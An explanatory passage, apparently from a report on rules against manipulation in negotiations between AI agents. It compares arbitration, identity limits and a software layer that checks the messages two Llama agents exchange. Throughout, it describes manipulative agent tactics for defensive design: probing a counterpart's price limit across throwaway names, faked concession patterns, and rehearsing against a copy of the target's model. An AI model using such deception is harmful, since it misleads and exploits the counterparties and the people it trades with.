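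A negotiation protocol could guarantee each side at least ten seconds to respond to a new offer. A seller could then no longer make its final ask too late for the buyer to counter.

The comparison with auctions has limits, though, because bidders compete with one another and the auction normally produces a sale even if they all stop bidding. Two bargainers who stop making offers get nothing. They can also keep extending the talks with trivial changes in price, which favours the side that loses less by waiting. A cap on extensions would prevent this but create a new fixed deadline.

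### Letting an arbitrator choose

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a final price and an arbitrator must choose one of the two. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any price. If the arbitrator splits the difference, each side gains by making an extreme offer. Stevens (1966) recommended final-offer arbitration to encourage reasonable offers.

Suppose the arbitrator chooses the offer closer to the price it considers fair. The two sides don't know that price, but they expect it to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8. If the buyer submits 70, the seller's choices are:

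| Seller's final offer | Chance that the arbitrator chooses it | Average price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 73% | 77.3 |
| 90 | 50% | 80.0 |
| 100 | 27% | 78.0 |
| 110 | 11% | 74.2 |
| 180 | Almost 0% | 70.0 |

The seller does best by submitting 90, and the buyer's best reply is 70. An offer of 180 almost guarantees that the buyer wins.

Brams and Merrill (1983) showed in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* that the two offers still don't meet in the middle. Farber (1980) found in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* that the gap widens with uncertainty about the arbitrator. If the standard deviation were 16, the offers would be about 60 and 100. The more risk-averse side submits the more moderate offer.

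Laboratory evidence doesn't suggest that final-offer arbitration produces more voluntary agreements. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1992) found that it led to at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, had 48 pairs of students bargain with numeric offers and no messages. Every form of arbitration led to more disputes than a rule that gave both sides nothing if they failed to agree, probably because the two sides had less to lose under arbitration. Disputes were most common under a hybrid procedure that should in theory have brought the two final offers together.

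The timing of the final offers may explain part of this. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) gave one side private information about the strength of its case. When the parties bargained before submitting final offers, disputes were 15 percentage points more common than under conventional arbitration. When they submitted offers first and could settle afterwards, disputes were 4 points less common, which the researchers treat as a similar rate. But in their model, a party with a weak case sometimes bluffs by submitting the offer that a strong case would justify.

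There is less field evidence on manipulation. Major League Baseball has used final-offer arbitration since the 1970s, and the United States has used it for some medical bills since 2022, so the procedure is workable. Bazerman and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, found that conventional arbitrators give less weight to the parties' offers when they are far apart. Extreme offers may therefore be less effective under conventional arbitration than its critics feared, although parties can still influence the award somewhat.

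A more basic problem with compulsory arbitration is that, in an ordinary purchase, it could force a seller whose lowest acceptable price is 95 to sell at 70. If the seller could reject the decision, it would no longer settle anything. Arbitration therefore suits disputes that the parties have to resolve somehow, such as a bill for treatment that a patient has already received.

### Limits on new names

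The seller described earlier found the buyer's limit in seven encounters, four of which ended without a sale. If the buyer refused to deal again with any name after one failed negotiation, the same search would use up four names. The marketplace could then make the search more expensive by charging for each new name.

The fee would have to be large to make the search unprofitable. Over the seven encounters, the seller earns 26 less by searching than by selling at 80 every time, but afterward it gains an extra 20 on every sale. If it expects 50 more sales, the fee would have to exceed 243 per name. An honest newcomer that hopes to gain 20 from a single sale could not pay that.

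Checking who owns each account would be more practical. The marketplace could then limit each owner's failed negotiations across all their accounts. Honest traders would lose some privacy, and the limit would also penalise sellers with high costs. Neither measure would stop separate firms from pooling their records or a manipulator from practising on its own copy of the target's model.

### Can software check the offers?

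Many of these rules need software to enforce them. Albayaydh and Zhao propose a layer between the agents that checks each message before delivering it. The layer returns messages that break a firm rule, such as an offer after the deadline. It delivers suspicious but valid messages with a warning and records everything.

Albayaydh and Zhao designed this layer and tested it by having two copies of a Llama model divide 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preferences, so an equal split achieved only 75% of the possible value.

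| Model | Average efficiency, format only | Average efficiency, with checks | Standard deviation, format only | Standard deviation, with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 78.2% | 15.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.5% | 82.8% | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |

The checks made the smaller model's results more consistent but hardly changed average efficiency. The drop in Llama 4 Scout's standard deviation is small enough that it could be due to chance, with 30 runs per condition. Neither agent was trying to exploit the other.

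Some of the printed rules could help a manipulator. Under one rule, the shares that the two agents claim in their latest proposals can't add up to more than the whole. An agent that moves first could claim 90%, and the rule, applied literally, would then bar the other from asking for more than 10%. Another rule requires an agent to give a reason code if it makes two concessions in a row, but requires no explanation from an agent that never concedes.

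Even well-chosen rules can't prevent valid offers from being misleading. A series of asks that levels off at a false limit can pass every check, because the layer has no access to the real limit. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their layer can't detect manipulation in messages that satisfy the rules. They also warn that an attacker could use the same software to search for weaknesses in a counterpart's system.

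### How the rules compare

The table leaves out the checking layer, which can only enforce the other rules.

| Rule | Extreme opening | False concession pattern | Deadline brinkmanship | Probing | Predictable concession rule | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price bounds | Reduced | Remains | Remains | Remains | Reduced for tit-for-tat | Blocks honest trades at unusual prices |
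| No withdrawn concessions | Remains | Remains | May get worse | Remains | Reduced for tit-for-tat | Target can't answer stubbornness by retreating |
| One sealed offer each | Removed | Removed | Removed | Remains across negotiations | Remains if bids are predictable | Some worthwhile trades fail |
| Random end | Remains | Riskier | Reduced | Riskier | Mostly remains | Honest talks end by chance |
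| Separate clocks | Remains | Remains | Stalling reduced | Remains | Remains | Slow agents lose turns |
| Extendable deadline | Remains | Remains | Last-second offers reduced | Remains | Remains | Talks can drag on |
| Final-offer arbitration | Extreme final offers punished | Remains | Reduced | Remains | Mostly remains | Can force a loss-making trade |
| Limits per verified owner | Remains | Remains | Remains | Reduced | Harder to learn | Less privacy, and some honest sellers shut out |
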